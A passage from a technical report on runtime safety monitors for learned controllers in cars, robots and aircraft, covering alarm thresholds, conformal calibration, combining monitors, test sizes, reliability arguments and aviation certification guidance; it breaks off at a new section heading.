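Most of the monitors described so far produce a score, and engineers must choose the threshold at which that score triggers an alarm. This is difficult because a controller makes so many decisions that even a small false-alarm rate per check can produce many false alarms per hour.

### Frequent checks and rare dangers

A car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 plans an hour. If a monitor checks every plan and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the good ones, it raises about 36 false alarms an hour. To average one false alarm in 100 hours, it would have to wrongly flag about 1 in 3.6 million good plans.

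The problem is worse because real danger is rare. Suppose one in every 10,000 one-second windows of driving is dangerous, or roughly one every three hours. A monitor detects 90 per cent of the dangerous windows and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe ones. In a million windows, it catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and raises 9,999 false alarms, so only 0.9 per cent of its alarms are justified. Detecting every dangerous window would raise this share to just 1 per cent, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01 per cent would raise it to 47 per cent.

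Precision measured in tests can therefore be misleading. In the Progress Probes study, for example, half of the robot runs were failures. A monitor whose alarms are usually correct in such a test can produce almost entirely false alarms in ordinary operation, where failures are rarer.

### A threshold from a small calibration set

RAIM takes its threshold from a known distribution of errors, and SelfOracle takes its threshold from a fitted curve. Conformal prediction needs neither. Engineers collect the scores of *n* runs in which nothing went wrong, sort them from lowest to highest, and use the score in position *k* as the threshold:

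*k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up

Here *α* is the acceptable false-alarm rate. The method works because a new run that resembles the old ones (a condition called exchangeability) is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking.

With 50 runs and *α* = 5 per cent, *k* is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new normal run exceeds it with a probability of at most 2/51, or 3.9 per cent. With ten runs, *k* would be 11, but there is no eleventh score. Even if the threshold is the highest score, the probability that a new normal run exceeds it is only guaranteed to be at most 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. Agia had ten calibration runs for the real chair-pushing robot, too few to guarantee the intended 5 per cent.

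Some teams leave out the "+ 1". *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes a failure detector for robots, does this and calls its false-alarm level approximate. With 20 runs, leaving it out would select the 19th score and raise the guaranteed false-alarm rate from 5 to 9.5 per cent.

The guarantee is also an average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. With 50 runs and the second-highest score as the threshold, there is a 28 per cent chance that the false-alarm rate is above 5 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule, based on the binomial distribution, that limits this chance. If the threshold is the highest of *n* scores, the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds *α* is (1 − *α*)ⁿ, so engineers need 59 runs to be 95 per cent confident of a rate below 5 per cent.

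Designers also have to decide whether to calibrate the threshold on scores from single checks or from whole runs. If a robot makes 500 checks in a run and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm, 39 per cent of normal runs will contain at least one false alarm. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) avoids this by calibrating on the highest score in each run, so its false-alarm guarantee covers the whole run.

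*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compared thresholds set separately for each moment of a run with thresholds set for whole runs, using the robot controller OpenVLA. The separate thresholds reached a balanced accuracy of 0.62, and the whole-run thresholds reached 0.74. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. The separate thresholds raised alarms earlier, after 15 per cent of a failed run on average instead of 45 per cent.

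Driving doesn't divide naturally into runs, but engineers could treat each hour as one. To guarantee that at most one hour in 100 has a false alarm, they would need at least 99 hours of trouble-free driving, or 299 hours for 95 per cent confidence.

### Why the guarantee weakens when conditions change

The guarantee limits false alarms only while conditions match those of the calibration runs. *Foundational World Models* lists a changed environment, different operator behaviour, worn hardware and drifting sensors as reasons why it may not hold in service. Retraining the controller can also invalidate it, since the new controller may produce different scores in the same situations. The guarantee does not limit missed detections, because the calibration set contains no failures.

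Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested thresholds under changed conditions. Their monitor makes small random changes to the weights of the robot controller π0.5 and measures how much the resulting actions differ. They calibrated it and several other monitors on 50 successful runs, then moved the objects in the scene without adjusting the thresholds.

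In one set of tasks, FIPER's score for the spread of plans ranked a failed run above a successful one 84 per cent of the time. But the threshold was in the wrong place, so balanced accuracy was only 0.63, and the monitor either missed more than 60 per cent of failures or raised false alarms on more than 60 per cent of successes. Lee and Har's monitor reached a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on the same tasks but only 0.61 on another set.

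A monitor can also become far too sensitive. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for a network that finds runways in camera images. One monitor compares four properties of each image, including brightness and the number of edges, with the training images. It rejected 19 per cent of the images that the network handled correctly. When the team added dense artificial fog, the network was still right in 71 per cent of images, but the monitor rejected 94 per cent of these.

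Engineers can calibrate a separate threshold for each known condition, such as rain or darkness, if they have enough trouble-free runs in each. They can't do this for unexpected conditions, where the monitor matters most, because they have no such runs.

### Adding up evidence over time

A fixed threshold treats every moment separately. The cumulative-sum rule (CUSUM) instead adds up small deviations until they amount to an alarm:

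*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ − *δ*)

Here *m*ₜ is the latest score and *δ* is an allowance slightly above the normal score. The sum stays near zero in normal operation, and the monitor raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold *τ*. Suppose normal scores are between 1 and 2, *δ* is 3 and *τ* is 10. A single spike of 12 raises the sum to 9, and normal scores then bring it back down. A lasting rise to 7 adds 4 at each step and triggers an alarm at the third reading. A fixed threshold of 10 on the score would instead flag the spike and miss the lasting rise.

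Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combined this rule with conformal prediction and a variational autoencoder. Such an autoencoder turns each image into a range of possible codes instead of a single one. The monitor processes each camera image in five steps:

1. Draw several codes, for example ten, and rebuild the image from each.
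2. Calculate the squared error of each rebuilt image.
3. Turn each error into a p-value, which is the share of calibration images with an error at least as large.
4. Combine the p-values into one number *M*, which is large if many of them are small.
5. Feed the logarithm of *M* into the cumulative sum.

The formula for the fourth step is

*M* = ∫₀¹ ∏ *εp*ₖ^(*ε*−1) d*ε*

For normal images, the p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each factor in the product then averages 1, but smaller p-values give larger factors. With *ε* = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 gives a factor of 5, and a p-value of 0.64 gives 0.625. The integral averages over all values of *ε*, so engineers don't have to choose one.

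The natural logarithm of *M* is about −1 when ten p-values are evenly spread and about 19 when all ten are 0.01. In one of the team's settings, where *δ* is 6 and *τ* is 156, the sum would stay at zero for normal images and rise by 13 with each strange one. An alarm would follow after 12 strange images in a row, or 0.6 seconds at 20 images a second.

### How quickly the conformal test detected rain

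Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor on an emergency braking system in the CARLA driving simulator. One network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a second controlled the brakes. They trained the distance network on rain levels from 0 to 20 out of 100 and used another 2,040 images for calibration. The rain affected the images but not the tyres' grip. In one unmonitored run with heavier rain, the distance error grew to almost 11 metres and the car hit the obstacle.

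Of 200 test runs, 92 exceeded a rain level of 20. Across six settings, the monitor missed none of these and raised at most two false alarms in the other 108 runs. On average, the alarm came 18 to 20 images, or 0.9 to 1 second, after the rain passed level 20. At 90 km/h, a car travels about 23 metres in that time. The team stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the test does not show whether a fallback could still have prevented a collision.

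The false-alarm result is also weaker than it sounds. The run the paper describes in detail lasted seven seconds. If the others were similar, the 108 normal runs total about 13 minutes, and no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 per hour. The team also seems to have tuned *δ* and *τ* on the same runs.

The paper's theory also wrongly treats the ten p-values as independent. They all come from one image, so an ordinary image that is hard to rebuild can make all ten small at once. A speed-limit sign had roughly this effect in one normal run. The formula alone therefore does not guarantee a false-alarm rate, and the threshold has to be set by experiment.

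Rebuilding ten images took 37 milliseconds, within the 50 allowed by the camera rate. Rebuilding 20 took 75 milliseconds, which is too slow, although the paper describes the method as fast enough. A second version takes about 2 milliseconds because it processes each image once and combines p-values from successive images. Its detection delays were 12 to 21 images, and it raised similarly few false alarms.

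The team also tested the monitor on an end-to-end controller that an attacker tried to mislead with black lines painted on the road. The monitor flagged all 105 attacks, including 36 that did not cause a crash. In the slides *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos suggests multiplying the reconstruction error by a saliency map, so that details the controller ignores count for less. This would help only if the map accurately shows which details the controller uses.

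### Waiting for three alarms in a row

A simpler way to reduce false alarms is to react only after three alarms in a row. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 per cent of plans and the errors are independent, three false alarms in a row occur about once in a million checks, or once in 28 hours at ten checks per second.

But successive camera images are almost the same, and a shadow that causes a false alarm is usually still there a tenth of a second later. Suppose 90 per cent of false alarms are followed by another. The same 1 per cent false-alarm rate then produces 36 bursts an hour, averaging ten plans each, and 81 per cent of these bursts last at least three plans. The rule would reduce interruptions only from 36 to 29 an hour. It would also delay every correct alarm by 0.2 seconds, or 2.8 metres at 50 km/h.

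Repeating a check helps more when the errors come from randomness in the monitor. When Yu and colleagues tested a rule requiring two flags in a row, only 2 of the language model's 16 false positives remained, compared with about 4 expected if the errors were independent. The model wrote a new analysis for each check, which may explain why its mistakes rarely persisted.

### Alarming on any monitor or on all of them

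Several monitors can provide more varied evidence than successive images can. Suppose two monitors each detect 90 per cent of dangerous windows and wrongly flag 1 per cent of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either can trigger an alarm, they detect 99 per cent of dangerous windows, but the false-alarm rate doubles to 2 per cent. If both must agree, they detect 81 per cent, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent. If one window in 10,000 is dangerous, 0.5 per cent of alarms are justified under the first rule and 45 per cent under the second.

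In practice, monitors make some of the same errors. Liu and colleagues ran two monitors together on simulated robot tasks. One, a detector, checks the current image for signs of failure, and the other, a predictor, estimates the risk after the next planned movement.

| Alarm rule | OpenVLA: failures caught, of 75 | OpenVLA: false alarms, of 75 | π0: failures caught, of 60 | π0: false alarms, of 90 |
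|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector only | 45 | 14 | 47 | 2 |
| Predictor only | 58 | 13 | 42 | 2 |
| Either | 62 | 21 | 51 | 3 |
| Both | 41 | 6 | 38 | 1 |

For OpenVLA, the monitors missed 13 of the same failures and shared 6 false alarms. Had they been independent, as the simple calculation assumes, they would have missed about 7 of the same failures and shared 2 or 3 false alarms. Combining them therefore helped much less than that calculation suggests.

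Liu and colleagues prefer to raise an alarm when either monitor fires, which gave earlier alarms with all four controllers they tested. But half of OpenVLA's runs in the table failed. If only one run in 1,000 failed, 0.3 per cent of alarms would be correct when either monitor could raise one and 0.7 per cent when both had to fire, so neither rule would be accurate enough for deciding when to stop a robot.

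In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) chose the opposite rule for FIPER, which raises an alarm only if both its scores exceed their thresholds. They argue that a robot can often handle an unfamiliar scene, and that brief uncertainty also occurs in successful runs. In Liu and colleagues' comparison on OpenVLA, FIPER had a higher balanced accuracy than Liu and colleagues' combined monitor (0.81 compared with 0.77), but its alarms came much later. FIPER's average alarm came after 81 per cent of the run, compared with 33 per cent for the combined monitor, counting a missed failure as a full run.

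The rule for combining monitors also affects conformal thresholds. If two monitors each have a guaranteed false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, sounding the alarm only when both fire keeps the combined rate at or below 5 per cent, but sounding it when either fires can raise the rate to 10 per cent. If either monitor can trigger the alarm, engineers who want 5 per cent overall would have to set each monitor's threshold for 2.5 per cent, which takes at least 39 calibration runs instead of 19.

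*From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a study of monitors for language models, gives the rule of thumb that it helps to accept either alarm when the monitors miss different failures, and to require both when they raise different false alarms. Sentinel fits the first case because it checks separately for erratic movement and lack of progress.

Dario and colleagues connected three monitors in series, so any of them could reject an image. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the operating domain, one was the image check described above, and one stored boxes of internal signals. The runway network was wrong on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

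| Monitors | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal signals | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The three monitors together caught almost half of the errors but rejected 41 per cent of the images. The errors they caught made up 9.7 per cent of all images, compared with 8.2 per cent if the same number of images had been rejected at random. Only the internal signals were clearly better than chance on these images. Adding a weak monitor to a chain in which any monitor can raise an alarm will always catch more errors, so a higher detection rate does not by itself show that the added monitor is useful.

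### Weighting the alarms

Engineers can weight alarms by how informative they are instead of counting them. In the earlier example, an alarm is 90 times as likely in a dangerous window as in a safe one, so it multiplies the odds of danger by 90. Silence multiplies them by about 0.1. If the starting odds are 1 to 9,999, one monitor's alarm raises the probability of danger to 0.9 per cent. If a second, independent monitor also raises an alarm, the probability rises to 45 per cent. If the second monitor stays silent, it falls to 0.09 per cent.

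These weights are smaller when the monitors' errors overlap. In Liu and colleagues' results for OpenVLA, an alarm from the detector multiplied the odds of failure by 3.2, and one from the predictor multiplied them by 4.5. If the two monitors were independent, an alarm from both would multiply the odds by 14.3, but it multiplied them by only 6.8.

A learned combination estimates such weights from recorded runs. Its inputs are usually the scores themselves, so two scores just below their thresholds can together trigger an alarm. Training it requires examples of failures, and the weights may be wrong for new kinds of failure. Adding inputs does not always improve the result, as Advani and colleagues found when they added internal signals.

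### Choosing between logging, slowing, handing over and stopping

A weak warning can justify a response milder than stopping the car, and a strong warning can justify one that would do more harm if the warning were false. For the car in the running example, engineers might assign the following losses on a city street. The units are invented, and real values would have to come from a hazard analysis.

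| Response | Cost of the response | Remaining harm if the danger is real | Best if the probability of danger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 0 | 10,000 | Below 0.2% |
| Slow down | 10 | 5,000 | 0.2% to 2% |
| Slow down and ask the driver to take over | 50 | 3,000 | 2% to 10% |
| Stop | 250 | 1,000 | Above 10% |

The last column follows from the other two. Slowing down carries a penalty of 10 units and prevents 5,000 units of harm if the danger is real, so it is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds 10/5,000, or 0.2 per cent. Stopping carries a penalty 200 units higher than asking the driver and prevents another 2,000 units of harm, so its limit is 200/2,000, or 10 per cent.

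If the car has a single monitor, the probability after an alarm is 0.9 per cent, so the car should slow down. If it has two independent monitors, it should only log the alarm when one goes off, and stop when both do. If the monitors overlapped as much as those in Liu and colleagues' test, the probability after a joint alarm would be about 28 per cent instead of 45, and the car should still stop.

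The limits depend on the situation. A needless stop is far more dangerous on a motorway. If its harm is set at 1,000 units, the limit for stopping rises to 47.5 per cent, and with a joint alarm at 45 per cent the car should ask the driver to take over instead. If the danger is only two seconds away, asking the driver is useless, and the car should stop at any probability above 6 per cent. When a planned path breaks a rule such as the safe following distance, the car should reject it without waiting for other monitors.

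Slow monitors suit the milder responses. A language model that takes several seconds to compare the stated reason with the path can log a mismatch or contribute to a takeover request, but it is too slow to trigger emergency braking.

Other systems call for different priorities. For an inspection robot, *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) accepts some missed failures to keep false alarms low. That may be reasonable if the robot, unlike a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, can try again after a failed inspection.

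Each false alarm also does more harm when false alarms are frequent. The single monitor in the example would slow the car needlessly 36 times an hour. By the figures in the table this is worthwhile, but few drivers would put up with it, and many would switch the system off. Engineers therefore need to limit alarms per hour as well. To keep needless slowing to about once an hour, the monitor could wrongly flag only 0.03 per cent of the one-second windows instead of 1 per cent.

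## Testing the monitor and arguing that it is safe enough

After choosing thresholds and responses, engineers have to show that the controller, monitor and fallback together are safe enough. They need tests in which things go wrong, a calculation of how much those tests prove, and an argument that an independent assessor will accept.

### From injected faults to silent running

Artificial faults are the easiest way to start testing a monitor, because engineers know exactly when each fault begins and can measure the detection delay. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, sort the threats to a perception network into types. They recommend testing the monitor against every threat that a safety analysis identifies, because a monitor may detect one type well and another badly.

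| Threat | What to inject or collect | Consequence for the design |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor failure | Faulty or shifted pixels, electronic noise | A backup sensor can take over |
| Changed conditions | Snow, fog, darkness | Noise reduction or a backup sensor may help |
| Known object with an unusual appearance | Pedestrians in winter clothes, for a detector trained in summer | Neither noise reduction nor a backup sensor helps |
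| Unknown type of object | A dog, for a network with no category for dogs | The fallback must not depend on identifying the object |
| Deliberate attack | Misleading black lines painted on the road | The car needs a monitor built for attacks |
| Error on an ordinary image | Familiar scenes that the network gets wrong | A check for unfamiliar input will not help |

Engineers cannot inject the errors in the last row, because nothing about the image is abnormal. They have to collect scenes in which the network fails. They can test a monitor that compares the stated reason with the path by pairing a path with the reason from another scene. Such mismatches are usually cruder than real ones, so a good result on them is only weak evidence that the monitor will catch real ones.

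The next stage is to replay recordings of real failures, which contain combinations of causes that nobody thought to inject. Engineers should set some recordings aside before they choose the thresholds, since a monitor tuned on a failure will probably catch it. A replay shows whether the monitor raises an alarm and when, but the recorded car cannot react to the alarm, so the replay does not show whether the fallback would have prevented the accident.

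In a closed-loop simulation, the alarm triggers the fallback and changes what happens next. The controller has to fail often enough to test the monitor, so Cofer's team deliberately trained the steering network for their taxiing aircraft badly. Besides the network trained only on morning images, they trained one only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. Three monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline, using GPS, conventional image processing and inertial sensors, and a selector picked the estimate with the highest confidence. Depending on where the aircraft was heading, the system slowed or halted it. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft made fewer needless stops on the runway. The presentation shows individual runs but doesn't give success rates.

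Finally, the monitor runs in real vehicles, logging its alarms without acting on them. This is the best way to measure false alarms, because the mix of scenes matches real driving. In *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems*, Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues recommend storing data from every monitored part of the system, so that engineers can later find failures the monitor missed and recalibrate it.

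Missed failures are much harder to count than false alarms. Nobody labels every second of driving, so engineers learn of a miss only if something else reveals it, such as the driver grabbing the wheel. They also can't learn how drivers respond to alarms while the monitor runs silently. And once they recalibrate the monitor, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

### High detection accuracy can hide a poor monitor

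If one in 10,000 one-second windows is dangerous, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Developers of out-of-distribution monitors usually avoid this problem by testing on equal numbers of normal and altered images, but the results of such tests can also be misleading.

Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to test whether a monitor recognises artificially altered data as unfamiliar. This is convenient because engineers know which images they altered. But unfamiliar input is not the same as failure, so Ferreira and colleagues want developers to measure instead how well a monitor detects wrong predictions.

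A monitor can recognise a condition such as fog accurately and still be poor at detecting the network's failures. Suppose a test has 500 clear images and 500 foggy ones, and the network fails on 50 of each. A monitor that flags every foggy image and no clear one recognises fog with 100 per cent accuracy, but it misses half of the network's failures, and 90 per cent of its alarms are false.

Even a high detection rate for real failures leaves out whether the alarm came in time and whether the response caused trouble of its own. Guérin and colleagues therefore proposed three measures in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), the same ones that Salvi and colleagues used for their fuzzy rules. For a complete vehicle, engineers can calculate them by running every simulated journey twice, once with the monitor and once without. If *H*₀ and *H*₁ are the numbers of collisions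 without and with the monitor, and *T*₀ and *T*₁ are the total journey times, then

hazards prevented = *H*₀ − *H*₁

hazards left = *H*₁

mission time lost = (*T*₁ − *T*₀) / *T*₀

Suppose that without the monitor the car has 40 collisions in 1,000 ten-minute journeys. The monitor raises an alarm before 36 of them, a detection rate of 90 per cent, but eight of these alarms come too late to prevent a collision. The car also stops needlessly in other journeys, and vehicles behind run into it five times.

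| Result | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 36 − 8 | 28 |
| New collisions caused by needless stops | | 5 |
| Hazards prevented | 28 − 5 | 23 |
| Hazards left | 40 − 23 | 17 |
| Mission time lost | 10,600 minutes instead of 10,000 | 6% |

A monitor that detects 90 per cent of failures reduces collisions by 58 per cent in this case. If collisions differ in severity, engineers can weight each one by its expected harm.

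Tests need to measure both the collisions a monitor prevents and the mission time it loses, because a car that never moves avoids every collision but completes no journeys. Simulated journeys usually contain far more danger than ordinary traffic, so they are suitable for counting hazards but exaggerate the safety gained for each minute lost. To estimate lost time realistically, engineers can multiply the number of false alarms recorded during silent running by the delay that one alarm causes in simulation.

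### What 300 detected failures can prove

The formula for false alarms in calibration runs also works for missed failures. If a monitor misses a share *m* of all failures, the probability that it catches every one of *n* independent failures is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If a monitor misses 1 per cent of failures, it has a 4.9 per cent chance of catching all 300 failures in a test. A test with 300 failures and no misses therefore supports a miss rate below about 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

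Supporting a lower miss rate takes proportionally more failures, and a single miss raises the number by more than half.

| Miss rate to support | Failures needed if the monitor misses none | Failures needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

Most published tests of monitors are much smaller. Sentinel caught all ten failures of the chair-pushing robot, but its true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent. Cai and Koutsoukos's rain monitor missed none of 92 rainy runs, so its miss rate in such rain could be as high as 3.2 per cent. The best monitors of stated reasoning in Yu and colleagues' study missed two of nine unsafe paths, or 22 per cent, but the true rate could be as high as 55 per cent.

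The failures also have to be independent. Three hundred consecutive images from one foggy drive count as closer to one failure than to 300. If engineers make ten variants of each of 30 recorded failures, the variants count as somewhere between 30 and 300 independent failures. In the worst case, they count as only 30, and a test with no misses would support only a miss rate below 9.5 per cent. Engineers who repair the monitor after a miss also need new failures for the next test, because the repaired monitor will probably catch the old ones.

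Real failures take a long time to collect. If a controller fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 300 failures would take 3 million hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 500 hours a year, would need six years, and the manufacturer would have replaced the controller several times by then. Engineers therefore have to rely mostly on injected and simulated failures, and then show that these resemble real ones.

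### When the controller and monitor fail together

Suppose the controller fails once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 per cent of failures. Multiplying the two gives one undetected failure in a million hours. But this holds only if the monitor misses no more often when this controller fails than it did in the test. What counts is the miss rate among the controller's own failures:

rate of undetected failures = rate of controller failures × probability of a miss, given a controller failure

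In a hypothetical test, engineers measure the 1 per cent miss rate by injecting faults at random moments of ordinary driving. One per cent of that driving takes place in dense fog, where the monitor misses 60 per cent of faults. In all other conditions it misses 0.4 per cent. The overall miss rate is 0.01 × 60 + 0.99 × 0.4, or about 1 per cent.

But the controller also has trouble in fog, so its failures do not occur at random moments. The table shows how the result depends on the share of its failures that happen in fog. The last column is for a fleet of 10,000 cars that each drive one hour a day.

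| Controller failures that occur in fog | Miss rate among controller failures | Average time between undetected failures | Undetected failures a year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 million hours | 4 |
| 10% | 6.4% | 157,000 hours | 23 |
| 50% | 30% | 33,000 hours | 110 |
| 100% | 60% | 17,000 hours | 219 |

The controller, the monitor and the measured miss rate of 1 per cent are the same in every row. If half of the controller's failures occur in fog, the car is 30 times more dangerous than the simple multiplication suggests. A test with 300 randomly timed faults would probably not reveal this, because only about three of them would occur in fog.

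To find such a weakness, engineers have to choose test failures that match the mix of failures the controller really has, or test each difficult condition separately. To support a claim that the miss rate is below 1 per cent in fog alone, they need another 299 failures in fog. They can also reduce the dependence by giving the monitor a sensor that fog affects less, such as radar.

### Littlewood and Rushby's possibly perfect monitor

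Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way around this problem in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in which One Channel is "Possibly Perfect"* (2012). They consider a complex channel that sometimes fails and a second one so simple that it may contain no faults. A channel is "perfect" if it will never fail in operation.

An undetected failure requires the controller to fail and the monitor to miss it. A perfect monitor misses nothing, so an undetected failure is possible only if the monitor is imperfect. Whether it is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, and does not depend on whether the car is now in fog or sunshine. For given values of the two probabilities, engineers can therefore multiply them:

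probability of an undetected failure ≤ *p*ₐ × *p*ᵦ

Here *p*ₐ is the probability that the controller fails in a given situation, and *p*ᵦ is the probability that the monitor is imperfect. The result is an upper limit because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses every controller failure. If each hour counts as one situation, *p*ₐ is 1 in 10,000. With 99 per cent confidence that the monitor is perfect, *p*ᵦ is 1 in 100, and the limit is again one in a million. Unlike the earlier figure, this one does not depend on an assumption about where the monitor's misses occur.

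The difficulty moves to the 99 per cent. Testing alone cannot establish perfection, so the confidence has to come from a simple design, a precise requirement and preferably a mathematical proof. It remains a judgement, and an assessor's doubts about the two channels may be linked. If the hazard analysis overlooked something, for example, both estimates could be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore let the assessor reserve a probability *C* for such shared doubts and assume that the system always fails if they are justified:

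probability of an undetected failure ≤ *C* + (1 − *C*) *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ

Even a *C* of 1 in 100,000 raises the limit in the example from 1 in a million to 11 in a million. The analysis also covers the opposite fault, a monitor that intervenes without cause. A reliable controller offers no protection against this fault, because the monitor can cause the accident by itself.

The argument is not useful for a learned monitor. Once a monitor has missed even one failure, it is known to be imperfect, so *p*ᵦ is 1 and the limit is the controller's own failure rate. Almost every learned monitor described so far has missed failures in its own developers' tests, and a small test with no misses gives little reason to believe that a monitor is perfect. Engineers can still measure a learned monitor's miss rate, but then they again face the problem of dependence.

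The argument suits monitors that compare a few measured numbers with a limit. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that must not hit people. Its monitor compares the robot's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser detects. Engineers could plausibly prove this comparison correct, but the proof would not cover a laser that fails to detect a glass door, so the calculation needs a separate failure rate for the sensor. Ferreira and colleagues also warn that defining a requirement directly on raw sensor data can make a monitor too cautious or impossible to build. For example, a laser can measure an object's distance but cannot detect whether a traffic light is red.

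Cofer's taxiing aircraft combines the two kinds. The monitors that estimate the distance from the centreline use conventional algorithms. Software tools used a formal specification to generate the logic that selects a monitor and chooses a response, along with a proof that the logic is correct. Another monitor assesses whether the network's input resembles its training data, and the system uses it only to decide when the network may resume control after a temporary intervention. A mistake in that monitor could return control to the network too early, but the conventional monitors would still be running.

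For the car, a learned monitor could likewise request extra caution without being able to overrule a simple distance check. The safety argument would then depend on the distance check alone. The learned monitor would still prevent some accidents, but the engineers would not have to claim how many.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA's Concept Paper Issue 02 (2024) sets out the agency's expectations for systems that assist people or work with them. Several of the paper's objectives amount to a specification for a runtime monitor.

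| Objective | What the applicant should provide |
|---|---|
| EXP-04 | An indication of confidence in the output, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty |
| EXP-05 | A check that inputs are within the operating domain, in both range and distribution |
| EXP-06 | A check that outputs are within the specified performance limits |
| EXP-07 | A check that confidence is at the specified level |
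| EXP-08 | A record of the results of these checks |
| EXP-09 | Recorded data that can explain the system's behaviour afterwards |

The word "distribution" in EXP-05 implies more than a range check, because brightness and speed could each be within their limits while the combination never occurred in training. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, call this kind of check an essential prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data. A safety argument that relies on the network's test score therefore also relies on the input monitor. These objectives don't set a miss rate for the monitor, so the applicant has to derive one from the safety assessment.

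EASA wants the records to be detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs around a deviation, and to show longer-term trends. For accident investigations, an airborne system also needs a crash-resistant memory.

EASA says that explanations should be clear and unambiguous and should help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate. They might include the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning and the factors it took into account. But a false explanation can also be clear and include all of these. EASA does list validity among the attributes of a good explanation, and it leaves applicants to identify and document their own methods. It mentions saliency maps as one example, although some saliency methods failed the randomisation test. EASA expects research to produce better techniques.

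Goodloe doubts that explanations strengthen assurance at all. He compares one kind to an aircraft's black box, which gives investigators evidence after an accident, and another to the technical details that help developers find bugs. A third kind is meant to build users' trust, but people often trust systems that do not deserve it. None of the three shows that the system meets a precise requirement. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues add that explanations are often misleading and that small, deliberate changes to the input can manipulate them.

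A monitor that checks explanations can still be part of a safety argument if its developers measure how many hazards it prevents, as they would for any other monitor. Nobody has yet done this in a closed loop for a monitor that checks stated reasoning.

EASA's guidance is not yet binding law. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the specifications to individual areas of aviation. EASA (2026) has also published a draft Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Issue 02 already notes that a fully autonomous system has no end user who needs an explanation. Engineers, authorities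 and investigators would still need one.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect degraded performance, drifting data and unexpected behaviour once the system is in service.

### A standard for monitors and a standard for learning

ASTM F3269, a standard practice for uncrewed aircraft first published in 2017 and revised in 2021, rests the safety case almost entirely on the monitor. It treats the learned controller as a "complex function" and guards it with monitors and a fallback, much as the Simplex architecture does. According to Cofer, the 2017 edition aimed to let the developer keep changing the complex function without having the whole aircraft certified again, provided the US aviation authority accepts the monitors and the architecture.

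Basing the safety argument on the monitors is attractive for a network that its developers retrain every few months, but it works only if the monitors do not depend on the network's internals. A geofence, which checks whether the aircraft is inside a permitted area, remains valid after retraining, while stored patterns of neuron activity do not. The argument also does not cover the controller's explanations, because whether its stated reason is true does not affect safety if the monitors reliably keep the aircraft within its limits.

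The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two aviation standards bodies, concerns the learned component itself. The standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, is meant to cover the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning. A joint committee formed in 2019 is writing it. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026.

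An assessor in late 2026 therefore cannot require compliance with it. Its requirements for explanations will be clear only when the final text appears. A separate EUROCAE report on reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, as are reports on use cases and supporting information. The reinforcement learning report matters for controllers like NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, whose developers used rewards to make the reasoning and the path agree. Delseny and colleagues also limited their white paper to supervised learning from a fixed dataset, as a reasonable first step towards certification. Early guidance is thus better suited to a network that recognises runways than to one that learned to plan and give reasons by trial and error.

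### Cars and driverless trains

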